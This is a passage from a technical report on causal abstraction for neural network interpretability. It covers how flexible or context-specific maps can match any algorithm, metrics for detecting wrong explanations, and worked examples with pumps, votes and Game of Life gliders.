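So far the map has stayed fixed while we chose the inputs. A researcher can also adjust the map. DAS does so by fitting a rotation of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible function can replace the rotation. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, with perfect IIA. The theorem makes five assumptions:

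- one can list the possible inputs one by one, as with sentences or digital images;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activations;
- in every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable in the algorithm its own unit and leave one spare in every layer;
- the network answers every input correctly.

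The proof constructs the map in two parts. The first part covers activations that ordinary inputs produce, and it assigns each input its own code number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of any concept.

The second part deals with swaps, which mix code numbers from different inputs into combinations that no ordinary input has. The map has to turn each combination back into activations, and nothing restricts how it does so. Because the code numbers identify the inputs that were mixed, we can work out the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the network give the same one. There are always enough suitable activations, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many swaps.

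In this construction the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the result into an output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

The assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second, if its activations are real numbers with unlimited precision. Among 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network, they found no two with the same activations. But the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

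### What flexible maps find in practice

To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps and compared them with rotations. In one task, hierarchical equality, they measured the IIA for the algorithm that first checks each pair. With rotations, it fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, while with the flexible maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps still scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

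The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to name the person who receives something, and the algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps reached almost perfect IIA on untrained Pythia models of all four sizes tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training. The scores for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

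A third experiment is the most worrying for anyone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the first method, with its two intermediate results at known places in the second layer. Rotations gave an IIA of about 1 for the first method and 0.75 for the second. For a network trained to use the second method, the scores were about 1 for the second and 0.65 for the first. With flexible maps, these differences almost disappeared.

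The flexible maps failed in one case, a third algorithm for hierarchical equality that copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A map trained on 1,280,000 swaps scored at most 0.55 on those swaps, but one trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 0.99 on its training swaps. A kind of map that can't fit a large data set may therefore fit a small one almost perfectly, and dividing the inputs into contexts turns one large data set into many small ones.

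### Linear maps with a new one for each context

Choosing a new map in each context gives the researcher the same kind of freedom, even if every map is only a rotation. Suppose a context contains just two inputs, which the network answers correctly and differently, and the person's rule is that the answer equals the concept. We can rotate the layer so that one coordinate runs along the line between the two activation vectors. The vectors then differ only in that coordinate, so swapping it turns one into the other, and the network gives the other input's answer, as the rule requires. The concept varies and both swaps succeed, but this would happen with any two such inputs.

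The activations of k inputs can differ along at most k − 1 directions, so swapping a subspace that contains all of those directions copies the source's activation completely. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of a layer's coordinates in their language models, which is 512 of 1,024 in the largest one. For any 513 inputs, some rotation lets that swap copy everything that distinguishes them. A context should therefore contain many more inputs than the number of directions the map swaps.

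This trick relies on the concept alone determining the answer within the context. If other variables also matter, copying the whole source copies them too, and the swap can fail. But choosing a narrower context can often fix those variables. In general, a function made of enough linear pieces can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so requiring each piece to be linear doesn't limit which of these functions the whole can approximate.

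### Keeping the maps simple

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps. The "P, Q and R" experiment supports this, since rotations distinguished the two algorithms and flexible maps barely did. However, Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that rotations give the better answer, and a rotation will miss a concept that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but states that nobody had yet found one of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

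Linear maps can also produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

With several contexts, we have to limit the whole collection of maps as well as each map. Limiting the number of contexts seems more reasonable than requiring the same directions in every context and letting only their interpretation change. That requirement would exclude the three-position switch, where the output copies A in one position and B in another.

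### Choosing contexts in advance and paying for them

One way to set that limit is to use the principle of minimum description length, by which a context is worth adding only if describing it takes less information than it saves.

In the earlier random graph, recording the results for the 105 pairs in a clique of 15 takes 105 bits, one for each coin toss. We could instead state that all the pairs agree, but we would also have to specify which 15 of the 1,000 inputs we mean. That takes about 109 bits, so describing the clique saves nothing. Describing a clique of 20 would save bits, since it would take about 138 and replace 190.

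A context defined by a variable takes far fewer bits to specify. Suppose we have recorded 100 yes-or-no facts about each input, such as whether the door is open. Each fact defines two regions, so naming one of the 200 takes fewer than 8 bits. If all 15 pairs in a region of six inputs agree, the probability of this happening by chance in at least one of 200 such regions is at most about 0.6%. In a random graph, a region of six that we named in advance is therefore better evidence than a region of 15 that we found by searching.

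This is also the argument for fixing contexts before testing. If we have no candidates in advance, we can use half of the inputs to find a region and the other half to test it. Neither precaution stops a researcher from proposing contexts after learning informally where the concept works.

The maps also take bits to describe. Choosing one direction in a layer of 1,024 units means fitting 1,023 numbers. At five bits each, a second map takes about 5,000 bits, far more than naming the context. It has to correct the predictions for thousands of swaps before it saves more bits than it adds.

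The exact penalty for complexity is debatable, because it depends on how we encode the maps and how precisely we record each number. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's activations. They tried measuring description length and using "control tasks", which check how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. Sutter and colleagues think the debate over probes never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity.

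### Testing on new inputs

If a context is only a list of inputs, we can't tell whether a new input belongs to it. This objection also applies to making every input its own context. To be testable, a context needs a rule that assigns new inputs to it before we see whether the swaps succeed. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained to predict an input's bucket provide such a rule.

New inputs can also expose a map that has memorised its training data. In the main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored reasonably well.

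But testing on new inputs does not always work. The score of over 80% on an untrained network for hierarchical equality came from new inputs, as did the nearly equal scores for the two algorithms in the "P, Q and R" experiment. New inputs of the same kind may share whatever regularity the map relies on, so they should differ from the original ones in a way that should not matter if the explanation is right, as the names did.

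### Contexts that the network computes

We could also require the context to be a variable inside the network. We could then change it, which we can't do with an arbitrary list of inputs, and test a prediction that no single local map makes. In the switch, if we change C from 0 to 1 and leave A and B alone, control of the output should pass from A to B. If an experimenter finds C in a network and this happens, the two maps belong to one mechanism.

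The theorem limits this reply too. A high-level model that includes the switch is also an algorithm, and with unrestricted maps we can find any algorithm's variables in any network that solves the task. Finding C is therefore informative only if its own map is simple and we tested it separately.

The requirement may also be too strict. Pictures of cats can leave part of a network inactive even if no unit represents "this is a cat". An explanation that covers only cat pictures could still be correct and useful, but it would give us no reason to think that the network itself switches between two ways of working.

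### Six planted failures

These replies are of little use if the score can't detect a wrong explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a predator–prey population and a computer processor. They also designed six small models so that a wrong explanation fits ordinary data or fails only under particular interventions.

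Their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), measures how far the results of a random intervention on the high-level model differ from those of a corresponding low-level intervention. It compares intermediate variables as well as the output. It also sometimes scrambles the unmapped variables, which the explanation treats as irrelevant.

| Planted failure | IIA | CAE without scrambling | CAE |
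|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An unmapped resource affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 2. Two unmapped variables form a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 3. The middle variable is wrong, but a later step compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 4. The explanation adds an effect of the middle variable that doesn't exist | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 5. The explanation is wrong only for a value that ordinary inputs never produce | Caught | Caught | Caught |
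| 6. The explanation leaves out a real effect of the middle variable | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Metrics that only compare outputs, or look for information inside the system, did not detect the failures consistently.

The third failure shows a weakness of IIA, which compares only the models' outputs. The low-level model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The explanation computes m = 3x and then z = ⅔m + 3. If the source input is x = 3, the swap sets m to 6 in the low-level model and to 9 in the explanation, but z is 9 in both, so the two models agree under IIA. If we instead set m to 6 in both models, z is 9 in the low-level model and 7 in the explanation.

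The results for the last two failures are harder to explain. In the fifth, an ordinary swap should never produce the value on which the models disagree, so IIA should miss the failure. In the sixth, IIA should detect the failure, because swapping the middle variable changes the output in the low-level model but not in the explanation. Méloux and colleagues report the opposite in both cases, possibly because of how they implemented the swaps.

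The second failure involves a context-specific independence. The output is

y = m or (a xor b)

where "a xor b" is true when a and b differ, and the explanation is simply that y equals m. This is correct in the context a = 0, b = 0. When a and b differ, y is always true and the arrow from m to y vanishes. CAE rejects the explanation because scrambling a and b takes the model out of the context. That is the right verdict on a claim about the whole model, but someone who makes only the local claim should hold a and b at 0 and scramble everything else.

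Adding contexts also means more testing. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for CAE to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. But if an explanation is wrong for a small share p of inputs, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p. An error that affects 1% of inputs takes about 300 random tests to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A general test could easily miss a context that covers 1% of inputs, so each context needs its own test.

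CAE also has limits. The advantage of scrambling appears mainly in the first two planted failures, because most of the ten larger systems have no unmapped variables to scramble. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that CAE doesn't rule out "gerrymandered" maps, made complicated enough to pass. It tests a given map without penalising the choices that went into making it.

Their gas simulation gives a good example of a context that needs no such choices. The ideal gas law treats particles as points that don't interact, so physicists expect it to work when the particles are far apart. At a density of 0.05, in the simulation's units, its error was about 0.02. The error rose steadily with density and was close to 1 above 0.45. The experimenter sets density, a single number, before the simulation starts, and theory predicts that the law should become less accurate as density rises.

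## When is one map with an error, or one more variable, better than several maps?

The ideal gas law is at least slightly wrong for every real gas, but people use it wherever the error is small enough. A researcher whose concept fits a network in only some contexts could likewise keep one map and accept an error. The researcher could also average over the details that the map loses, or add variables to the person's model until one map is enough. The pump example below, the probabilities in the voting example and the comparison with local maps are new to this report.

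A machine overheats unless it gets at least 10 litres of coolant a minute. It has two pumps, each of which delivers 10 litres a minute when it runs. The coolant from pump 2 passes through a valve that is shut on 2% of days. Let P₁ and P₂ be 1 when the pumps are running, and let V be 1 when the valve is open. The flow F, in litres a minute, is

F = 10·P₁ + 10·V·P₂

The operator thinks in terms of N, the number of pumps that are running, and expects a flow of 10N.

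| Pumps running | Operator's prediction | Flow, valve open | Flow, valve shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pump 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 10 |

As with the heaters in the flat, N has an exact local map for each context. The map is P₁ + P₂ while the valve is open and P₁ alone while it is shut.

### One map and its error

Beckers and colleagues measure how far a high-level model is from an exact abstraction. They use a distance between high-level states, which in this case can be the difference in flow. For every allowed low-level intervention and every setting of the exogenous variables, they follow both routes in the commuting equation and measure the distance between the results. The largest distance is the model's error, and an error of zero means that the abstraction is exact. The valve counts as exogenous here, so the error covers the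 case where it is shut. Running pump 2 alone then gives no flow where the operator expects 10 litres, so the error is 10.

A single rare case can determine the maximum error. Minimising it can also lead to a strange rule. If the operator predicted 5 litres for one pump and 15 for two, the error would never exceed 5 litres, but the prediction would be wrong whenever a pump was running.

For models with probabilities, Beckers and colleagues offer several gentler measures:

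- The error can be an average over the exogenous settings, for the worst low-level intervention. Running pump 2 alone is wrong by 10 litres on 2% of days, which gives 0.2.
- It can also be an average over the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. If operators who run one pump choose pump 2 half the time, the error for N = 1 falls to 0.1.
- It can be the probability of a serious mistake. For mistakes of 10 litres or more, this is 2% for the worst intervention.

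They defend averaging with the example of setting a room to 70 °F (21 °C). Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce that average, but nobody who sets a thermostat means this, and a heater with a fan will almost never do it. They argue that abstractions are often meant to leave such cases out.

The shut valve is also rare, but it isn't a freak case of this kind. The valve is shut about seven days a year, and on those days running pump 2 alone always leaves the machine without coolant. Like an average IIA, the average error of 0.2 litres doesn't show this. The operator's predictions would have the same average error if they were 0.2 litres too high every day, which would do no harm. We can tell these cases apart by reporting the error for each valve position, which is 0 litres when the valve is open and 10 when it is shut, but only if someone has recorded the valve's position.

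The choice of distance matters too, and Beckers and colleagues leave it to the researcher. We could count an error only when the operator expects enough coolant and the machine doesn't get it. Running both pumps with the valve shut would then have no error, since 10 litres is enough, while running pump 2 alone would have the maximum error.

Abstraction can also magnify errors in the low-level model. Beckers and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as combining an approximation, which treats molecular collisions as frictionless and elastic, with an abstraction, which replaces the particles' energies with a temperature. If we abstract exactly and then approximate to within some error, the result stays within that error. If we approximate first, the abstraction map may magnify the error. For example, if a map separates liquid from gas at 322 kg/m³, a small error in density near that threshold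 can change the result from liquid to gas.

### Averaging over what the map loses

In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim let one high-level intervention stand for a random choice among the low-level interventions that map to it. They call the resulting high-level model a projected abstraction.

In one of their examples, 100 people vote on a law, and the high-level model records only the total number of yes votes. Only the first person's vote decides whether the law passes. A total of sixty yes votes may or may not include the first person's, so the total violates the abstract invariance condition, which requires the same value to have the same effects.

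Suppose that everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. When there are 60 yes votes, the first voter's is among them 60% of the time, so the averaged model gives the law a 60% chance of passing. With 61 yes votes the chance is 61%. These frequencies are correct. The model also correctly predicts the effect of persuading an opponent chosen at random, because there is a 1% chance that this opponent is the first voter, whose vote decides the result. But the predicted one-point gain is wrong if we choose whom to persuade, because persuading the second voter changes nothing, while persuading the first ensures that a law that would have failed passes.

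The average also depends on how likely each person is to vote yes. If everyone becomes more favourable to the same degree, 60 yes votes still mean a 60% chance that the law passes, because the first voter is still no different from the others. But if only the first voter changes, and now votes yes one time in ten, a law with 60 yes votes passes only about 14% of the time, even though the map and the way votes decide the result are unchanged. A change in the input distribution makes the average wrong when it alters the mix of settings behind a given total, but not when it only alters how common each total is.

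Xia and Bareinboim's main example concerns insurance. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3 but only 10% of the time under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, and the high-level model distinguishes only cheap from expensive. One company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, while a second company does the reverse. If we give someone a cheap plan, the averaged model therefore predicts that a claim will succeed 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second. The overall figure is 50% if the companies are the same size and 59.6% if the first has 70% of the customers. (The paper uses both sets of market shares for this example.)

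In the detailed model, the company affects claims only through the plan. The averaged model also needs an arrow from company to claim, because the company indicates which cheap plan someone probably has. To test whether such arrows matter, Xia and Bareinboim trained models on images of coloured digits, using a map that kept only whether an image was light or dark. The model without the extra arrow never learned the right answer, while the error of the model with it shrank as the data grew.

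There is only one expensive plan, so once we know that a plan is expensive, knowing the company adds no information about claims. The extra arrow vanishes in that context, and in a labelled graph its label would be {expensive}. Averaging can therefore create a context-specific independence in the high-level model that doesn't correspond to any change of mechanism in the low-level model.

Xia and Bareinboim interpret "give this person a cheap plan" as choosing a cheap plan at random according to the usual frequencies, taking into account the causes of the variable we intervene on, such as the company. They also consider giving the person whichever cheap plan they would have bought anyway, but this is undefined for people who would have bought the expensive one, and we can rarely observe what someone would have done. They prove that, with the random choice, an averaged model can match the low-level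 model on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question. This removes the error only because an intervention on the concept now means a random choice.

Interchange interventions with randomly chosen source inputs already do something similar, because they set a network's activations to particular values as often as those values occur in the test inputs. Those frequencies may not apply if users write different prompts.

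For the pumps, averaging over the choice of pump and the state of the valve gives a 99% chance of 10 litres when one pump is running, and a 1% chance of nothing. This includes the risk of no flow, which the rule F = 10N leaves out. But if pump 1 is removed for repair, "one pump" always means pump 2, and the real chance of no flow doubles to 2%. If the valve also jams shut, that chance rises to 100%, but the averaged model still predicts 1%.

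### Adding variables to the person's model

In the logic puzzle that GPT-2 learned, researchers improved an incomplete hypothesis by adding an intermediate variable. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane, 2026) gives a systematic way to find missing variables when the low-level model is linear and its graph is known. Users have to define only some of the high-level variables, typically a treatment and an outcome.

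They aim to remove hidden common causes, which arise when the person leaves out a low-level variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Interventions may still translate correctly, but observational data no longer determine the treatment's effect. A model without hidden common causes is called causally sufficient.

To check for this, Massidda and colleagues assign a block to each high-level variable. The block contains the variable's own group of low-level variables, plus every ungrouped variable that influences the group without passing through another group. They prove that the high-level model is causally sufficient exactly when no two blocks overlap. (The proof assumes that the low-level model has no hidden common causes, and that influences don't happen to cancel out.)

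One of their examples has five low-level variables:

X₄ = X₁ + X₂ + 2·X₃ + noise  
X₅ = 2·X₁ + X₂ + 2·X₃ + X₄ + noise

The person's treatment is X₄ and the outcome is X₅. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are in both blocks, so the person's model needs at least one new variable. Three separate variables would work, but X₂ + 2·X₃ can replace X₂ and X₃, because raising X₂ by two has the same effect on both the treatment and the outcome as raising X₃ by one. X₁ must stay separate because its direct effect on the outcome is twice its effect on the treatment, whereas for X₂ and X₃ the two effects are equal.

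Massidda and colleagues present two algorithms. The first uses only the graph. It finds variables in the overlap that have an arrow to a variable in just one block, and these must join new groups. It tries every way of dividing them into groups, discards any division in which only some members of a group influence another group, and repeats until no blocks overlap. This finds every solution from which no new variable can be dropped. There can be a great many such solutions, and in some small test models with five common causes, the search reached its limit of 10,000.

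The second algorithm uses observational data to choose among the solutions. It estimates by regression how strongly each new low-level variable affects the known high-level ones, then groups variables whose effects are proportional, such as X₂ and X₃. The person must also supply the weights that define the treatment and the outcome.

Massidda and colleagues tested this on simulated models, after hiding every high-level variable except the treatment and the outcome. With 20,000 samples, the algorithm found exactly the right groups at least 93% of the time when each group had up to three variables, and at least 80% of the time for larger groups. With 50,000 samples, the average was 99%. It estimated the treatment's effect well even with less data, because most of its mistakes split one correct variable into several. As they point out, a good estimate of the effect therefore doesn't show that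 the new variables are correct.

Sometimes no extension exists, for example when the person has combined two low-level variables into one concept and only one of them influences a hidden common cause. Adding the common cause would break the rule that all members of a group must influence the same groups. To add it, the person would have to give up or redefine the original concept, but the algorithm never changes the concepts it starts with.

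The method also cannot represent the pump valve. In a linear model each influence has a fixed strength, so an arrow cannot disappear when another variable takes a particular value. We could apply the method separately for each valve position, but then we would be using contexts again.

Adding variables by hand works for the pumps, but adding V alone isn't enough. With the valve shut, one running pump may give 10 litres or nothing, depending on which pump it is. The exact model therefore needs P₁, P₂ and V, which are all the inputs of the low-level model, and it no longer uses the number of pumps.

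If a shut valve instead halved the flow from both pumps, the pumps would remain interchangeable and the operator would need only N and V. The flow would be 10N with the valve open and 5N with it shut. An extra variable works well when the context changes how strongly a concept acts, but separate maps become useful when it changes which low-level settings count as the same.

A new variable also has to make sense to the person using it. X₂ + 2·X₃, for example, has no name, and the data determine it only up to scale and sign, so which end to call "high" is arbitrary. The person must learn what the variable measures, how to observe it and how it interacts with the concepts they already have. Ten extra yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations. If the person can't observe a new variable, they have to average over it and lose its advantage for individual predictions.

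### Comparing the options on the pumps

| Approach | Prediction when one pump runs | What it leaves unsaid | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map with an error | 10 litres, with an average error of 0.1 | When the error occurs | Pump 2 runs alone with the valve shut |
| Averaged map | 10 litres with probability 99%, otherwise none | Which pump and which days are dangerous | Use of the pumps or the valve changes |
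| More variables | 10 litres from pump 1; 10 or none from pump 2, depending on the valve | Nothing about the flow, but it drops the count | The operator can't observe or keep track of all the variables |
| Local maps | 10 litres, if "one pump" has the right meaning for the valve's position | What happens to the count when the valve moves | The operator misjudges the valve, or it is half open |

The best choice depends on what errors cost. Suppose an overheated machine costs €5,000 and running a second pump for a day costs €10. An operator who trusts the rule F = 10N runs one pump, chosen at random, and loses €50 a day on average. An operator with the averaged map sees the 1% risk and runs both pumps, for an extra €10 a day. The local maps show that pump 1 counts as one pump in either context, so an operator who compares them can run pump 1 alone and lose nothing. An operator with the full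 model would make the same decision.

If the valve is shut only one day in 1,000, a randomly chosen pump costs €2.50 a day in expected damage. Running the second pump costs more than that, so the averaged map and the simple rule now lead to the same choice. A second map would save at most €2.50 a day and might cost more than that to find. One map is enough for a rare context where errors cost little, provided that the map's error in that context is reported separately.

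If the valve is shut half the time, relying on one randomly chosen pump would cost €1,250 a day. The averaged map still limits the loss to €10, but only because running both pumps is cheap and safe in every context. If the power supply could run only one pump at a time, the averaged map would offer no protection, while the local maps would still identify pump 1. A frequent context also provides enough data to fit and test its own map. It therefore usually justifies a separate map or, if the same settings stay interchangeable, an extra variable. Averaging is more useful when nobody can observe the context in time and the mix of cases is stable.

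Rare contexts where errors are very serious are the hardest to handle. Averaging over all contexts makes them look unimportant, and there may be too few examples to fit a second map. But showing that a map fails takes much less evidence than finding a better one. A few tests with the valve shut would show that the number of pumps no longer predicts the flow. The operator can then treat N as undefined on those days and measure the flow directly.

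## Are switching edges enough when the objects themselves move?

In the pump example, pump 2 is the same machine whether the valve is open or shut, and the context changes only whether it affects the flow. In context-specific independence (CSI), the variables always stay the same while the edges between them appear and vanish. Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment, argued in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (September 2025) that many concepts don't correspond to a fixed set of variables. A dog stays the same dog while its cells die and new ones grow, and even the number of cells changes. A human mind might one day move from neurons to a computer. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, a pattern called a glider moves across the grid and soon occupies none of the cells it started on.

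Conversely, the same low-level variables can represent different concepts at different times, as Ruthenis points out in *Research Agenda*. The cone cells in an eye respond to a tree now and a face a moment later, and the front page of a newspaper covers different events each day. Similarly, a language model's activations at the fifth word of a prompt may represent a city in one prompt and a verb in the next.

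Ruthenis tried two remedies. One was to treat the glider as a single variable computed from the entire grid. The other was to add explicit "switch-variables" that control which part of the world one is looking at, which is close to what a context does in CSI. Ruthenis found both instructive but clunky, without working through an example. The glider is simple enough to show what goes wrong. (The calculations for the glider, the slider and the half-open door are new here.)

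### One glider in 40,000 contexts

Each cell in the Game of Life is live or dead, and all cells update at once. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. A glider has five live cells inside a three-by-three box. It goes through four shapes, and after four generations the first shape returns, one cell further along a diagonal. (The post gives three generations.)

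This system has plenty of context-specific independence. A cell's next state has nine parents, the cell itself and its eight neighbours. Changing a given neighbour makes no difference for 158 of the 256 combinations of the other eight parents, so the arrow from that neighbour has a long label. But the labels are the same everywhere on the grid and don't indicate that gliders exist.

Suppose a 100 by 100 grid wraps around at the edges and contains one glider heading down and to the right. The glider has 10,000 possible positions and four possible shapes, which makes 40,000 contexts. If we give each context its own map, we have to list five live cells for each one, or 200,000 in total. The local definition also holds the context fixed, but the glider leaves its context after one generation, so a separate map can identify the glider in one context but can't describe how it moves.

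We can do much better by starting with one map, f, for a glider in the top left corner. It gives the glider's shape, from 0 to 3, based on the nine cells of the box, and is undefined if they contain anything else. To get the map for a box that is a columns further right and b rows further down, we shift the whole grid back by that amount and then apply f:

τ₍a,b₎(grid) = f(grid shifted back by a and b)

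This works because the update rule is the same for every cell. Shifting the grid and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then shifting it, so if the map passes its tests in the corner, it passes them everywhere. We need to list only 20 cells, five for each shape, and test four contexts instead of 40,000. The high-level model contains only the box's position, the shape, and a rule for how they change. The shape advances by one each generation, and over every four generations the box moves one cell down and one cell to the right.

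The shift also lets a researcher predict what happens in contexts that nobody has seen. A single glider returns to its starting state after 400 generations, so someone who watches it indefinitely will see only 400 of the 40,000 contexts. Separate maps fitted to those 400 would not help with the other 39,600. The shift covers them all, but predictions based on it would fail on a grid with walls, for example, or when another object comes close enough to disturb the glider.

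Interchange interventions need the same change. If the glider is at the top left in the base and at the bottom right in the source, copying the top left box from source to base erases the glider, while copying the bottom right box adds a second one. To move the glider, we have to copy from one set of cells to another. Likewise, when a language model represents the same concept at different word positions in two prompts, a swap at a fixed position may fail.

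### Moving a map by a rule

CSI therefore has no way to record that the maps in different contexts are one map, moved by a rule. The rule has to be a symmetry of the low-level model, meaning a transformation that leaves its equations unchanged. In the three-position switch, the output copies A when C = 0 and B when C = 1, so it stays the same if we exchange A and B and also move the switch from one of these positions to the other. This symmetry turns the map X = A into the map X = B, so we can count them as one.

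The flat with two heaters has no such symmetry between its contexts, because relabelling the heaters cannot undo the effect of shutting the door. We therefore still need a separate map for each context.

Ruthenis proposes to generalise the shift. Image-recognition networks often apply the same feature detector at every position in a picture, so they can still recognise a dog when it moves to the left. Ruthenis would attach a much broader "suite of symmetries" to each learned concept, and calls the resulting ability "truesight". Given new data, the system would try transformations one by one until it found a familiar concept, starting with those most likely in light of the other concepts it had already recognised.

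This is still a sketch, which Ruthenis places at the "pre-formalization stage". It also faces a circular problem, because recognising a concept in a new form requires knowing the concept, while learning the concept requires recognising that many forms are examples of it. A third part of the agenda, on assembling suitable data sets, is supposed to solve this, but Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for it.

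The search also brings back the problem of overly flexible maps. Ruthenis concedes that some function maps anything to anything else, so a system that may try every transformation will find a glider in any data. The proposed safeguard is to favour transformations that are likely in a simple, orderly universe. This works well for gliders, because there are only 10,000 shifts and we can check that each one is a symmetry. For a mind on new hardware, the transformation is a complete re-encoding, and we can't list the allowed re-encodings in advance. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about reversible maps shows that a match means little without such a list.

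Readers of the post suggested ways to avoid a blind search. One proposed first identifying the cells that change over time, which reveals the glider's trail. Another compared the problem to a computer program in which the result of one function determines which function to call next. For instance, we can use the glider's position to decide which cells to examine to find its shape.

Some AI systems already use a rule to decide which edges are present. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) considers scenes such as billiard balls on a table. Any two balls might collide at some point, so a single graph for all times would connect almost every pair. The network instead computes a new graph at each step by applying the same learned rule to every pair of objects, with a penalty for each connection. Two balls get an edge when they are about to collide, but not when they are far apart. Because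 the rule applies to pairs, the number of objects can vary between scenes.

However, SPARTAN relies on a separate component to find the objects. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) uses "slots", vectors each meant to describe one object wherever it is in the image, and assumes that these are the right causal variables. *Causal Process Models* (2025) also builds a new graph of interactions at each step, based on the current image. If a slot follows its object, it solves the glider's problem for that object, since the same slot keeps describing the object as the pixels change. Whether a slot does this depends on how it is computed from the image, so a correct graph between slots wouldn't be enough to show it.

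### When the context changes by degrees

A switch has a few distinct positions, but a door can be anywhere between open and shut. In a comment under *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, one reader brought up CSI and suggested a version for contexts that vary continuously. Take a context value y and a graph G over some variables X₁, X₂ and so on. The proposed error of G in that context is

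D(y) = KL( P(X | y) ‖ ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ in G, y) )

The first distribution is the true one in the context. The second is the closest one that G allows, and we obtain it by multiplying the probability of each variable given its parents in G. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record an observation from the first distribution with a code designed for the second. An error of zero means the graph fits the context perfectly.

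Two variables, X₁ and X₂, are each 0 or 1. X₁ is a fair coin toss, and X₂ agrees with it with probability (1 + y)/2. The graph G has no edge between them. At y = 0.5 they agree 75% of the time, so the two agreeing pairs of values each have probability 0.375 and the other two each have 0.125. Under G, all four pairs have probability 0.25. The divergence is therefore 0.75·log₂(1.5) + 0.25·log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits.

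| y | Chance that the variables agree | Error of the graph with no edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 1 | 100% | 1 bit |

For two variables and no edge, this error is their mutual information in the context. As *Detecting Dependencies in Sparse, Multivariate Databases Using Probabilistic Programming and Non-parametric Bayes* (2016) explains, CSI holds exactly when that quantity is zero, which happens only in the first row. Strictly speaking, the edge is present at y = 0.01 too, but the error there is only about 0.00007 bits. We would need about 140,000 observations to gather ten bits of evidence for the edge. A graph that is present or absent must change suddenly at y = 0, while the error rises gradually. (The comment notes this continuity, which always holds if the probabilities change continuously and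 the variables have finitely many values.)

The measure doesn't penalize extra edges. A graph with an edge between X₁ and X₂ has zero error for every y, so we need either a penalty for edges or a tolerance for error. We can see how a tolerance works by replacing the switch between A and B with a slider s that runs from 0 to 1. A and B are independent fair coin tosses, and the output copies A with probability 1 − s and B with probability s.

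| Slider s | Error with an arrow only from A | Error with an arrow only from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 0.14 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.55 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If we tolerate an error of 0.1 bits, we can use the map X = A up to about s = 0.19 and the map X = B from about 0.81. Between these values we leave the concept undefined. At either boundary the person's rule, that the output equals X, is still right about nine times in ten. The data determine the boundaries once we have chosen a tolerance.

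Low divergence is not enough to justify a map, however. The measure uses only the distribution in the context, so, as with the mountain stream in winter, it can report no error for a graph that leaves out an intact mechanism. It also measures errors in edges, and, as with the door left ajar, a concept can fail while every edge stays in place. If the door is open by a fraction d, the front room's temperature is

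T = 12 + 4·H₁ + 4·d·H₂

With one heater on, the temperature then depends on which heater it is, and the two possible values differ by 4·(1 − d) degrees. We should therefore track this difference, which is the error of the map itself. It is 4 degrees when the door is shut, 2 when it is half open and 0 when it is fully open. Someone who can accept a difference of half a degree can use the number of heaters that are on whenever the door is at least seven-eighths open.

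### Regions instead of single values

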